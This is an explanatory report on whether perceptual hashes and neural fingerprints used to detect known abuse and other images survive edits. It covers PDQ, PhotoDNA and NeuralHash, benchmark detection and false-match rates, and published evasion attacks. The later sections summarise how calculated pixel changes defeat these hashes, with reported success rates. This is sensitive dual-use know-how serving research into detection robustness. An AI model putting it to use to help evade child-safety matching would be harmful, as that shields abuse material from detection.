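# Do perceptual hashing and content fingerprinting survive generative image transformations?

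## What are perceptual hashes and neural fingerprints?

Perceptual hashing recognises an image by a short code computed from its pixels. This code stays nearly the same when someone resizes, recompresses or lightly retouches the picture, unlike the codes used in computer security, which change entirely when a file changes at all. Online platforms, police forces and child-protection organisations use perceptual hashes to find copies of images already confirmed as illegal or harmful. Newer systems do this with a neural network, which turns the image into a list of numbers called a neural fingerprint, descriptor or embedding. The word "fingerprint" on its own covers both kinds. Generative models can now redraw part or all of an existing picture, a change that the designers of the older methods did not have in mind.

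### Recognising an image without keeping it

A platform cannot simply keep a known image of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to check new uploads against, because possessing the image may be a crime. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test of hashing software by researchers at the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, points out that when a computer fails to recognise a copy, an investigator, forensic examiner or analyst has to look at it. The paper conservatively estimates that there are hundreds of thousands of these repeat exposures a year in Australian law enforcement alone.

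Companies can avoid both problems by storing a code for the picture, called a hash, and leaving the picture itself with the few bodies that may lawfully hold it. A company that holds only the hash can still recognise a copy of the picture, according to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), and companies can share hashes more easily than files. A shared database of hashes of confirmed images is called a hash list.

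The simplest code for this purpose is a cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1. It depends on the exact bytes of the file, so identical files always give identical codes, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. Cryptographers want this "avalanche effect", but it makes the code useless for finding altered copies, and most copies in circulation are altered somehow. Dalins and colleagues describe how shared files pick up watermarks, captions and new file formats, sometimes because an offender wants to disguise them and sometimes because the sharing service converts everything it receives. Microsoft says it developed its own system for the same reason, because resizing a known photograph or adding a small mark used to be enough to hide it.

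Perceptual hashes let images be compared by degree of similarity, not only for an exact match. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the British communications regulator, describes the aim as producing very similar codes for very similar files, so that the distance between two codes approximates how alike the images look to a person.

### A worked example

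To compute a simple perceptual hash, software turns a picture grey and shrinks it to sixteen cells, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 255 (white). It averages the sixteen values, then goes row by row, writing 1 for every cell brighter than the average and 0 for every other cell. The table shows the results for an original, a copy brightened by 60 points, and an unrelated picture.

| Image | Grey values, row by row | Average | Hash |
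|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 190 60 50 / 210 180 70 40 / 90 80 160 170 / 30 20 150 113 | 113.3 | 1100 1100 0011 0010 |
| Brightened copy | 255 250 120 110 / 255 240 130 100 / 150 140 220 230 / 90 80 210 173 | 172.1 | 1100 1100 0011 0011 |
| Unrelated image | 40 180 170 60 / 190 50 30 200 / 70 160 80 150 / 210 90 20 100 | 112.5 | 0110 1001 0101 1000 |

Every grey value in the brightened copy differs from the original, yet fifteen of the sixteen bits agree. Each bit records only which side of the average a cell falls on, and brightening raises the cells and their average together. One bit flips because two cells reach the maximum of 255, which limits the average's rise slightly, to 58.75 points. As a result, the last cell, which had been just below the average, ends up just above it.

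The Hamming distance between two codes of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. Here it is 1 between the original and the brightened copy, and 8 between the original and the unrelated image, which is the average for two random 16-bit codes. Someone must choose a match threshold, the largest distance at which the system still declares two images copies. With a threshold of 3, this toy system would accept the brightened copy and reject the unrelated image.

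For a whole hash list the rule is the same. If $H(m)$ is the hash of an uploaded image $m$, and $D$ is the list, the upload matches when some entry $h$ in $D$ satisfies

$$d(H(m), h) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $d$ is the distance and $\varepsilon$ the threshold. Raising $\varepsilon$ catches more altered copies (a higher detection rate) and also sweeps in more unrelated images. Ofcom treats the right setting as a matter of context, since one service may prefer to miss some copies and another may prefer to check some innocent pictures.

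People report false-match rates in two ways. The rate per comparison is the chance that an unrelated image matches one particular entry on a list. The rate per query is the chance that it matches any entry, which grows with the length of the list. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, a benchmark of openly available methods, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) say that a service with millions of registered images needs a rate per comparison of one in ten million or lower. Even at one in ten million, if comparisons were independent, an unrelated upload would have about a 10% chance of a false match against a list of one million entries, and about a 63% chance against a list of ten million.

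### PDQ, step by step

The toy example is a simplified version of average hashing, a real method that uses an eight-by-eight grid and produces 64 bits. It is very quick to compute, but according to Ofcom, many kinds of alteration defeat it. One improvement, difference hashing, records whether each cell is brighter than its neighbour. Another, pHash, describes the picture as a sum of waves instead of comparing cells. Facebook (now Meta) wrote PDQ from scratch, taking inspiration from pHash, and released it as open-source software in 2019. The letters stand for "perceptual", the discrete cosine transform at the core of the method, and the quality score that comes with each hash.

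The documentation of a third-party version on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, gives the steps in order:

1. Shrink the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. Convert it to greyscale.
3. Smooth it by averaging neighbouring pixels, and reduce it to a 64-by-64 grid.
4. Apply the cosine transform and keep a 16-by-16 block of low-frequency results.
5. Find the median of those 256 numbers, then write 1 for each number above it and 0 for each of the others.

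Step 4 does most of the work. Each of the 256 numbers measures how strongly the picture resembles one pattern of light and dark waves. If $g(x,y)$ is the brightness of the cell in column $x$ and row $y$, the number for a pattern with $u$ half-waves across and $v$ half-waves down is, apart from a scaling factor,

$$C(u,v)=\sum_{x=0}^{63}\sum_{y=0}^{63} g(x,y)\,\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{128}\,\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{128}.$$

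Slow waves capture where the large light and dark areas lie. PDQ discards the fast waves, which capture the texture and fine edges that compression and resizing disturb most. The formula also explains why simple changes of tone have little effect on the hash. Adding the same brightness to every cell alters only the flat term, where $u$ and $v$ are both zero. Multiplying the contrast by a positive constant multiplies every $C(u,v)$ and the median by that constant, so no bit changes as long as no cell reaches pure black or white. Cropping, however, shifts every feature relative to the waves and can flip many bits at once.

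Because step 5 uses the median, half the bits of a normal PDQ hash are 1s. If two hashes have the same number of 1s, every 1 lost at one position must be matched by a 1 gained at another, so the distance between them is always even. Dalins and colleagues saw this in their tests, where files that had only changed format came out at distance 0 or 2 and never at 1. They report the matching threshold as 30 or fewer differing bits, while the pkg.go.dev documentation quotes Meta's instructions as 31 or fewer. The two thresholds are equivalent for ordinary images, since an even distance can't be 31.

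Two random 256-bit codes differ in 128 bits on average. If each bit were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would be 8, so a distance of 31 would be about twelve standard deviations below the average and chance matches would almost never happen. But in the police collection of abuse images, Dalins and colleagues found that some bits were disproportionately 0 or 1, which they think is because many of the pictures have similar compositions. The coin-toss calculation therefore understates the risk of false matches, and the actual rate has to be measured.

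In an extreme case of the same problem, a nearly uniform image, such as a blank wall, has so little structure that its bits mean very little. PDQ gives such an image a low quality score so that a service can leave it out. PDQ can also produce extra hashes for versions of a picture that are mirrored or rotated in 90-degree steps. Dalins and colleagues warn that the extra hashes slow searches and give unrelated images more chances to match.

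### PhotoDNA and NeuralHash

PhotoDNA is older than PDQ, and the public knows much less about it. Microsoft developed it in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid, then at Dartmouth College, and licenses it to qualifying organisations. Microsoft describes the method only in outline: the software turns the image grey, lays a grid over it and assigns a number to each tiny square. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, two cryptographers at KU Leuven in Belgium, point out that Microsoft has not disclosed the exact algorithm, how it measures the distance between two hashes, or the threshold for a match. A PhotoDNA hash is 1,152 bits long, and outside researchers usually treat it as a row of numbers. They compare two hashes by adding up the differences between corresponding numbers, or by taking the straight-line distance between the hashes,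 instead of counting the bits that differ.

Leaked code has let researchers compute PhotoDNA hashes for images of their choice, but there was no public description of the mathematics behind them until March 2026. That month, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) published the first mathematical description of a function they call "Alleged PhotoDNA" in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*. Its outputs were identical to PhotoDNA's for every image in a large test database. This is strong evidence about how the original behaves, although the function is a reconstruction and not Microsoft's specification.

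PhotoDNA would be hard to replace whatever researchers found. More than 150 organisations use it, according to a 2023 European Commission report quoted by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel. Hashes from different algorithms are not interchangeable, and Ofcom knows of no way to convert an existing list from one algorithm to another. Switching would mean recomputing every hash from the original images, which many list holders do not have.

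NeuralHash, which Apple presented in 2021, uses a neural network to select image features. Apple planned to use it to check photos on users' devices during upload to iCloud, but withdrew the plan after heavy criticism over privacy and security. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that the software is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose Apple has not disclosed.

*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes how Apple's NeuralHash turns an image into bits. The software resizes the image to 360 by 360 pixels, in colour, and feeds it to a fairly small network of 1.8 million parameters, which outputs 128 numbers. Apple trained this network with contrastive learning. In each round, the network received an image, an altered version of it (rescaled or cropped, for example) and a different image. Training adjusted the network to produce similar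 numbers for the first two and distant numbers for the third.

The 128 numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 128-dimensional space. NeuralHash divides that space with 96 flat boundaries, called hyperplanes, and records which side of each boundary the point falls on as one bit. If $z$ is the network's output and $b_i$ is the direction perpendicular to the $i$-th boundary, bit $i$ depends only on the sign of $b_i \cdot z$. Nearby points lie on the same side of most boundaries, so they share most of their bits. If the boundaries pass through the origin in random directions, two outputs that point 15 degrees apart will differ in about 8 of the 96 bits on average, and two outputs at right angles will differ in about 48. Struppek and colleagues divide the Hamming distance by the length of the code so that hashes of different lengths can be compared, which turns these distances into roughly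 0.08 and 0.5.

### Neural fingerprints

The 96 bits are, in effect, a rounded-off record of the direction in which the network's output points. Rounding saves space and speeds up searching, but it discards detail, and a service with enough storage can keep the numbers themselves. These make up a neural fingerprint. The usual way to compare two of them, $a$ and $b$, is by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

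which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The threshold now works the other way round: a pair has to reach a minimum similarity to count as a match, where a pair of hashes has to stay within a maximum distance.

Neural fingerprints take up more storage than perceptual hashes. The smaller version of DINOv2 that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested gives 384 numbers per image. At 32 bits each, that makes 12,288 bits, or 48 times the length of a PDQ hash. They also tried multiplying those numbers by a secret random matrix and keeping only the signs, a technique NeuralHash also uses, which reduced the fingerprint to 256 bits, the same length as a PDQ hash. The boundary between hashes and neural fingerprints is therefore not sharp, and it matters less than the task the developers trained the network on.

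SSCD is a neural network for detecting copied images. Its developers trained it, much as Apple trained NeuralHash, to give an image and a heavily altered version of it similar fingerprints. They also added a term to the training objective that spreads the fingerprints of different images apart. Two photographs of the same chair from different angles count as different images, so a good copy detector should not match them.

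DINOv2 and CLIP are general-purpose networks, trained to produce numbers useful for many tasks, such as sorting pictures by subject. Meta trained DINOv2 on a large collection of unlabelled images, and OpenAI trained CLIP on images paired with captions. The numbers describe a picture's subject more than they identify the particular picture. According to Kazempourradi and colleagues, such fingerprints can therefore survive severe rotation or distortion that leaves the subject recognisable, but they may also match the two photographs of the chair. In the researchers' own tests, the copy detectors outperformed DINOv2, but not by enough to make the general networks irrelevant. The choice matters for generative edits because a model that redraws a scene may preserve its subject while replacing most of its pixels.

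### Attacks and attackers

All of these systems can fail by accident or be made to fail on purpose. An evasion attack deliberately alters a known image so that it no longer matches. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts an evasion attack as successful only if the image matched before the change, which excludes ordinary misses. A collision attack deliberately alters an unrelated image so that it matches a listed one. Two unaltered images can also share a hash by chance, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel call a natural collision. An inversion attack tries to reconstruct an image from its fingerprint, which would undermine the assumption that hash lists are safe to share because they don't reveal the images.

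A white-box attacker knows the system's internals, including the hashing function and the threshold, while a black-box attacker has to work from what the system returns or from experience with other systems. According to Ofcom, matching resists attack best when its operators keep every part of it secret, but public scrutiny could reduce accidental errors and would probably make people more willing to accept the technology. Secrecy no longer offers much protection for the three algorithms above, because Meta published PDQ, researchers have extracted NeuralHash's network from Apple's devices, and Deryck and colleagues have described a working equivalent of PhotoDNA. Thresholds and hash lists are easier to keep private.

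### Who uses matching, and what it cannot find

The best-known use is detecting CSAM. Platforms compare uploads with hash lists from bodies such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, and police use the same technique to sort seized collections. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a consortium of technology companies, maintains a hash list for terrorist material. StopNCII, a British service, helps adults who fear that someone will spread their intimate pictures. The person's own device computes the hash, and only the hash leaves the device. Rights holders also look for unlicensed copies of their work, and search engines find other places where a picture appears. Provenance services use a fingerprint to reconnect a picture with the record of its origin after a platform removes that record.

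In each of these cases the system compares the images themselves without identifying what they depict. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two very similar photographs of different hamburgers might. A match with an entry on a CSAM list is therefore evidence that an upload is a copy of a picture somebody has already examined. The absence of a match shows only that nothing on the list is close enough to the upload, which could still be harmful.

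A classifier, a model that developers train on examples to judge what a picture shows, can flag an abuse image that nobody has listed, even the first time it appears. It also makes different kinds of mistakes from a matching system. In 2022 it emerged that two fathers had lost their Google accounts after the company's classifier flagged pictures they had taken of their own children for medical reasons. A matching system would almost certainly have passed those pictures, because they were not on any list. A reviewer with lawful access to the original can check a match by comparing the two pictures. A classifier's flag comes with no original to compare, so the reviewer has to judge the content itself.

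An abuse image that a generative model has reworked does not fit clearly under either method. Matching may still find it, because it comes from a listed picture. But once the model has redrawn enough of it, it will no longer match any hash list, just like a picture that nobody has listed.

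## How well do they match copies after ordinary edits?

Platforms routinely recompress pictures, and people crop them or add captions. The match rate after these ordinary edits is the baseline for judging how generative models affect matching.

### A benchmark of 21 methods

In October 2026 Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 21 openly available image fingerprinting methods. They built a registry, which served as the hash list, from photographs in Amazon product listings. The registry started with 5,000 registered pictures and 100,000 others that the methods might confuse with them. Removing 6,015 near-copies left 98,985 pictures. The researchers then made 35 altered versions of each of 2,000 registered pictures and searched the whole registry for each version. An altered copy counted as detected only if its original came first in the results and passed the match threshold.

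The same edits were applied to photographs of products that were not in the registry, so any match was false. Half of these photographs were used to set each method's threshold, and the other half to check it. Every method therefore has the same false-match rate, which makes the detection rates comparable.

The three researchers work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops provenance software but made none of the methods they tested. They used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft the text and write the benchmark's code, and they have published the scripts and the result of every query. The benchmark includes only one of the three best-known hashes, PDQ. They left out PhotoDNA because its licence permits only child-safety work, and NeuralHash because the public copies come from Apple devices and carry no licence.

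At a false-match rate of one in ten million comparisons, the best copy detector, the winner of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge, found 75.5% of the altered copies. The other copy detector, SSCD, found 71.2%. The larger of two DINOv2 models found 65.0%, and PDQ found 49.5%. Both copy detectors were trained on images licensed only for non-commercial research, so DINOv2 was the best method that a company could deploy as released.

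In the benchmark, adding PDQ's hashes for mirrored and rotated versions raised its rate to 54.6% at the same false-match rate. Dalins and colleagues had concluded in 2019 that these extra hashes would need a substantially different threshold to be useful.

These percentages depend on the mix of edits. Each original produced 36 queries, including the unaltered picture, and roughly 16 of them were either unaltered or changed only in compression, size, tone, sharpness or noise. A method that caught exactly those would score about 44%, not far below PDQ's result. PDQ would find nearly all copies on a platform where nearly all of them differ only in compression or size, but far fewer than half where users often crop pictures and paste them into other pictures.

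### Why some edits do so little harm

Nearly every method in the benchmark matched copies almost perfectly after compression, resizing and changes of tone. The hashes withstand these edits because they discard fine detail and record only relative brightness.

Geometric edits, such as cropping and rotation, move every feature within the frame, so hashes match the edited copies much less reliably. Neural fingerprints did far better, because copy detectors are trained on heavily altered pictures and the subject that DINOv2 responds to is usually still in the picture.

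Overlays, in which someone places a picture inside a screenshot or on top of another photograph, were the hardest type of edit for every method. A single fingerprint of the whole image also reflects the picture's surroundings, and Kazempourradi and colleagues conclude that it cannot reliably match such a copy.

Added borders can also cause false matches. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared a million Flickr photographs using six hashes. With pHash, unrelated photographs differed in 49% of their bits on average. Adding the same black border to every photograph lowered that figure to 43%, because they now had the border in common. The border hardly changed NeuralHash's average.

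The benchmark also measured how often the true original ranked first in the results, whatever its score. The larger DINOv2 model ranked it first for 87.2% of queries, but for about 22% of queries the top-ranked original scored below the threshold. The gap was much smaller for PDQ, which ranked the original first for 57.9% of queries and found it above the threshold for 49.5%. When PDQ misses a copy, the original usually isn't the top result, so a looser threshold would recover little.

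### False matches grow with the list

If a list has $N$ entries and the false-match rate per comparison is $p$, an unrelated upload produces on average

$$N \times p$$

false matches. For a list of ten million images and a rate of one in ten million, that is one false match for every innocent upload. This is an average: some uploads match several entries and others match none, which is why the chance of at least one false match came out earlier at only about 63%, assuming independent comparisons. Real comparisons aren't independent, since a picture that resembles one entry often resembles others, but the chance can never be higher than $N \times p$.

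The benchmark's registry is about a hundred times smaller, so the same rate gives about one false match per hundred unrelated queries. The check on the second half of the unregistered photographs gave similar results. PDQ wrongly matched 267 of 26,820 queries (1.0%), and the smaller DINOv2 model wrongly matched 180 (0.7%).

A service that checks uploads against a list of ten million entries would need a false-match rate of one in a billion per comparison to expect only one false match per hundred unrelated uploads. At that rate, a million unrelated uploads a day would still produce about 10,000 false matches daily.

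The benchmark is too small to measure a false-match rate of one in a billion. The half used to set thresholds supplied 27,684 queries, or about 2.7 billion comparisons with the registry, so that rate would produce fewer than three false matches. Kazempourradi and colleagues report a rate only where they would expect at least five, so the strictest rate they report is one in a hundred million. Tightening the rate from one in ten million to one in a hundred million lowered SSCD's detection only from 71.2% to 69.7%, and the smaller DINOv2 model's from 61.2% to 57.1%.

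Some short hashes cannot detect copies at such low false-positive rates. Average hashing ranked the true original first for about half of the queries, but it detected no copies at a false-positive rate of one in ten million. Too many unrelated product photographs had identical 64-bit codes, so even requiring an exact match produced too many false positives.

### What a looser threshold costs

The trade-off is clearest in a part of the benchmark that adds a second check, which compares small details of the query with the stored original. This check is the same in every row below, and only the fingerprint threshold changes. The strict threshold is set to produce false matches for 1% of unregistered queries before the second check, and the loose one allows one false match in ten thousand comparisons.

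| Method | Threshold | Altered copies detected | Unregistered queries falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (smaller) | Strict | 60.4% | 104 of 26,820 (0.4%) |
| DINOv2 (smaller) | Loose | 79.3% | 4,390 of 26,820 (16.4%) |
| PDQ | Strict | 48.1% | 134 of 26,820 (0.5%) |
| PDQ | Loose | 55.9% | 2,565 of 26,820 (9.6%) |

With DINOv2, the loose threshold detected 19 percentage points more of the altered copies and produced 42 times as many false matches. With PDQ, it detected only 8 points more and produced 19 times as many false matches.

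At these rates, false matches would far outnumber correct ones if few uploads were copies of listed images. If a service received a million uploads and 100 were altered copies, DINOv2's strict setting would find about 60 of the copies and falsely match about 3,900 other uploads. The loose setting would find about 79 and falsely match about 164,000. A real service might produce far fewer false matches, because these rates come from searching product photographs against other product photographs, which resemble each other more than a random upload resembles a random listed image. The loose setting would still find more copies at the expense of more false matches, and the service would have to review the extra matches or act on them without review.

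### Near-copies in the registry

Product catalogues reuse designs, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones or the same ring with different stones. Before scoring, Kazempourradi and colleagues treated two pictures as duplicates if any of PDQ, SSCD or DINOv2 rated them as very similar. They then repeated the evaluation twice, first requiring two of the three to rate the pictures as very similar, and then without identifying duplicates. The table gives detection at one false match in ten million comparisons.

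| Method | Any one of the three | Two of the three | No clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 contest winner | 75.5% | 66.5% | 21.2% |
| SSCD | 71.2% | 51.2% | 21.7% |
| DINOv2 (larger) | 65.0% | 53.7% | 19.9% |
| PDQ | 49.5% | 47.1% | 21.4% |

Without the clean-up, the gap between the best neural fingerprint and PDQ disappears. The clean-up removed 486 of the 2,000 unregistered photographs because they were near-copies of something in the registry. If they stay in and count as unrelated, the threshold has to be strict enough to reject nearly all of them, and it then rejects most of the altered copies too.

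The middle column gives reason to doubt the headline figures, because SSCD loses 20 points when a second method has to confirm each duplicate, while PDQ loses about 2. SSCD was one of the three methods used to identify duplicates, so the original rule automatically removed any pair that SSCD scored as very similar, including pairs that might have counted as its mistakes. SSCD still ranks above PDQ under the stricter rule, but its lead shrinks from about 22 points to 4.

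A match between near-copies is useful if the aim is to find every use of a design, but a mistake if the aim is to identify one particular file. The researchers found 54 recoloured or remounted versions of registered photographs and used them in 216 queries. SSCD matched them to the registered picture 139 times and PDQ 31 times.

Near-copies affect measurements on other collections too. In McKeown and Buchanan's 50 million comparisons of unrelated Flickr photographs, PDQ distances had a standard deviation of about 8.2 bits, almost exactly the 8 expected if each bit were random. But the closest pair differed in only 10 bits, compared with about 84 expected for random bits. McKeown and Buchanan had removed only byte-identical files, so some near-copies probably remained. *A-Tag* (2026), which describes a system for tagging files cryptographically, gives more direct evidence. Of about 20 million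 supposedly unrelated pairs, eight fell below its threshold of 30 bits, and all eight were duplicates or near-duplicates. Without them, the closest pairs were 80 to 100 bits apart.

Other pairs with close hashes are unrelated images. *MONET* (2026), an open collection of images and captions for training image generators, used the 64-bit version of pHash to remove duplicates. The paper reports groups of pictures whose hashes differed by a single bit but which shared only their layout, including pictures of a shoe, a memory card and a pill, each centred on a white background. *MONET* added SSCD as a second stage to deal with such errors.

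### Tests of PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

The kinds of edits that hurt matching most in the benchmark also did so in older tests of the deployed hashes. Dalins and colleagues found PDQ nearly perfect on resized and converted files and much weaker after rotation and cropping. They argue that rotation and cropping should count as deliberate attempts to avoid detection because they change the material so much. Kazempourradi and colleagues, however, include a light crop in their simulation of what ordinarily happens to an image on social media. A service that uses Dalins and colleagues' definition of "ordinary" edits will report a much higher success rate on them than one that uses Kazempourradi and colleagues' definition.

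Struppek and colleagues tested the first version of NeuralHash on about 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. Moderate compression changed about 2% of the hash's bits on average, and changing the colour saturation altered 1% to 2%. The larger geometric changes flipped around 30% or more. Decreases in brightness and contrast had almost no effect, but strong increases changed many bits, probably because they turn bright areas pure white and erase the differences between them.

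Detection rates depend on how many differing bits a system allows, so they can't be read from the average share of changed bits alone. McKeown and Buchanan found that heavily compressed copies differed from their originals by less than one NeuralHash bit on average, yet only 49% had exactly the same hash. A system that required identical hashes would miss about half of these copies, while one that allowed a few differing bits would miss very few.

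The same issue affects a comparison of all three deployed hashes by Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They edited 1,000 ImageNet photographs in four ways and counted how many hashes changed by more than a given share of their bits. For each hash, compression changed more than 10% of the bits, the strictest limit, in at most 3% of the images. Rotation changed the hashes far more, as did a filter that darkens a picture unevenly, which alters its large pattern of light and dark.

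Whether PhotoDNA matches resized images depends almost entirely on the limit set for how many bits can differ between matching hashes. With a limit of 10% of the bits, 99% of resized images would fail to match. At 20%, 55% would fail, and at 30%, none would. Madden and colleagues prefer the 30% limit because most unrelated images differ by more than that, and on this basis they call all three hashes robust to resizing and compression. But 30% of a PDQ hash is about 76 bits, and Meta recommends a limit of 31, or 12%. At that limit, PDQ would miss between 0% and 27% of the study's resized images.

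The PhotoDNA figures, including the 99%, may partly reflect the choice of measure. Madden and colleagues count differing bits, whereas other outside researchers usually treat a PhotoDNA hash as a row of numbers. Counting bits can make a tiny change look large, because the neighbouring numbers 127 and 128 differ in all eight bits in ordinary binary.

### From products to people

Matching could work better or worse on photographs of people than on product photographs. A product usually sits alone on a white background, so a crop may remove little except white space, while the same crop of a family photograph removes part of the scene. White backgrounds also give unrelated products similar hashes, which forces a stricter threshold than varied photographs might need.

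Kazempourradi and colleagues ran a smaller test on photographs from the 2021 contest's collection. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and summarises performance across all thresholds. PDQ scored 0.52 on the products and 0.30 on the photographs, and the larger DINOv2 model fell from 0.70 to 0.46. The contest winner's score rose from 0.82 to 0.92. But the two tests used different edits, and the contest's collection was made with the same editing software as the winner's training, so the change from products to photographs explains at most part of these shifts.

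The product tests are least informative about different photographs of the same person. The benchmark included 1,000 other photographs of registered products, and no method wrongly matched more than 0.7% of these at the threshold meant to allow false matches for 1% of unregistered queries. But two catalogue photographs of a chair may show it from opposite sides, while two photographs of a person from one session can have the same pose, room and lighting and may be taken a fraction of a second apart. A service that blocks intimate images would make a serious mistake if it matched an ordinary portrait to a listed picture from the same session, and the product results don't show how often this would happen.

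Outside researchers cannot fill this gap for abuse images because they may not lawfully collect them. Dalins and colleagues found uneven bits in the hashes of a police collection, which suggests that similar compositions make hashes less distinctive there. Only the police and the organisations that hold the original images can measure how much this raises the false-match rate.

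## Can a known image be altered so that it no longer matches?

Researchers who know how a matching system computes its codes can alter almost any picture so that it no longer matches, often without a visible change. For attacks made without that knowledge, reported success rates range from 0% to 100%, and researchers disagree about which of these figures describe a realistic attacker. Unlike the edits in the previous section, these evasion attacks choose changes for their effect on the code.

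### Why a small change can be enough

In the sixteen-cell picture from the worked example, the last cell has a brightness of 113, just below the average of 113.3, so its bit is 0. Raising that cell by one level, to 114, puts it above the new average of 113.4 and changes its bit to 1. Of the 32 ways to change one cell by one level (sixteen cells, up or down), only this one changes the hash. Random changes would probably have no effect, but anyone who knows the rule can find the right cell at once.

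Changing one bit does not defeat the toy system, because its threshold of 3 means at least four bits have to change. The first bit takes almost no change to the picture, but each further bit requires a larger one. The cell next closest to the average has a brightness of 90, more than 23 levels away, and the others are further away. A report that someone "changed the hash" therefore means little without the number of bits changed.

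Real hashes have the same weakness on a larger scale. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million values, while a PDQ hash contains 256 bits. *It's Not What It Looks Like* (Hao, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes a perceptual hash as a compression function that approximates human perception and has to be fast enough to search billions of pictures. A huge number of slightly different pictures look the same to a person, but only some of them count as a match for the original.

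Deliberately chosen changes to an image can affect its hash far more than random changes of the same size. Suppose that one number inside a hash is a sum of 10,000 brightness values, some added and some subtracted. If random noise moves every value up or down by one level, most of the changes cancel out, and the sum typically moves by about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. If someone instead moves each value by one level in whichever direction increases the sum, the sum moves by 10,000, which is a hundred times as far. This is why a hash can survive heavy compression and still fail after a much fainter change that was calculated to alter it.

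### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker can calculate which direction to change each pixel, but a black-box attacker has to find out by trial, submitting a picture, looking at the code that comes back, changing the picture a little and submitting it again. Each submission, called a query, reveals little because a code changes only in whole bits. A very small change to the picture usually returns the same code, and a larger one may flip several bits at once for reasons that are hard to separate.

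Even in most black-box studies, the attacker can see the hash of every submitted image. Someone uploading to a platform normally can't, and a match may lead to a closed account or a police report. An attacker who can run the same hash function on a private computer avoids this problem. Otherwise, the remaining option is a transfer attack, which means altering the image to evade a different system and hoping it also evades the real one.

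### Studies from 2021 to 2023

Hao and colleagues attacked reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture. They built a search engine with about 1.28 million pictures that used 64-bit pHash and returned any picture whose hash differed from that of the submitted picture in up to 20% of its bits. They then altered 50 ordinary photographs and 50 photographs of faces. They could see the hash of any picture they submitted, but didn't use knowledge of how the software computed it. The search still found every original when they aimed to change about 15% of the bits. When they aimed for about 31%, it missed the original for all of the ordinary photographs and 94% of the faces.

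The same team then attacked commercial search engines, whose codes they could not see. They counted an attack as successful if it removed every relevant picture from the first page of results. The attacks succeeded for every picture they tested on TinEye and Microsoft Bing, and for 64% of those tested on Google.

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, studied client-side scanning, in which the user's device checks pictures before an encrypted messaging service sends them. They tested PDQ and several simpler hashes, but none based on a neural network. In a large black-box test, they could alter more than 99.9% of the pictures to evade detection while preserving their content, and they concluded that the scanning systems then under discussion were not robust. Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023), in *Squint Hard Enough*, attacked PhotoDNA and PDQ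 and reached a similar conclusion about existing perceptual hashes.

Struppek and colleagues extracted NeuralHash's network from a Mac, which gave them full knowledge of the system. They altered 10,000 ImageNet photographs and changed the hash of every one. They first counted a single changed bit as success, although that would defeat only a system that requires identical hashes. They then raised the requirement in stages until half of the bits had to change, and still succeeded with every photograph.

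The changes to the images were slight. Struppek and colleagues measured them by structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images. It averaged 0.9999 when one bit of the hash had to change and 0.96 when half the bits did. In the toy example, each additional bit was much harder to flip, but a white-box attacker can flip many bits at once with a single faint pattern spread across thousands of pixels.

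### Newer attacks on the deployed hashes

In *Atkscopes*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a single method to alter 50 ImageNet photographs, and evaded pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash with every one. The attack on NeuralHash was white-box and the other three were black-box. The method ran on ordinary computers, whereas earlier attacks by Prokos and colleagues could take hours on specialised hardware for one picture.

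Zhang and colleagues defined success strictly for PDQ. They compared all 12,246 pairs of 157 unrelated photographs and used the smallest distance as the threshold. For PDQ this was 92 bits, about three times the limit of 31 that Meta recommends. Changing that many bits visibly damaged the pictures. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, with 0 meaning identical, and Hao and colleagues regard pictures that score around 0.1 as still similar. Zhang and colleagues' altered pictures averaged between 0.19 and 0.24 for three of the hashes, and between 0.45 and 0.49 for PDQ. They acknowledge that they prioritized success and speed over image quality. A service that follows Meta's advice would lose the match after far fewer changed bits, so the PDQ pictures are probably more damaged than evasion requires.

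Kazempourradi and colleagues included attacks in their October 2026 benchmark, using 100 product photographs for each test. They counted a picture as evading detection when its score fell below the threshold for one false match in ten million comparisons. White-box attacks succeeded on all 100 pictures against DINOv2, CLIP, SSCD and the winner of the 2021 contest, even at the smallest change the researchers allowed.

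PDQ was harder to evade. Its final step turns numbers into bits, which hides the effect of small changes, so the researchers first had to build a smooth approximation of the published algorithm. With it, they evaded PDQ for 22% of the pictures at the smallest change and for 97% at four times that amount. Even the largest changes in this test altered each pixel by only a few levels of brightness.

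### Does an attack on one system work on another?

*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of client-side scanning by security researchers including Harold Abelson and Ross Anderson, described attacks on perceptual hashes as highly transferable, meaning a change that defeats one hash will probably defeat many others.

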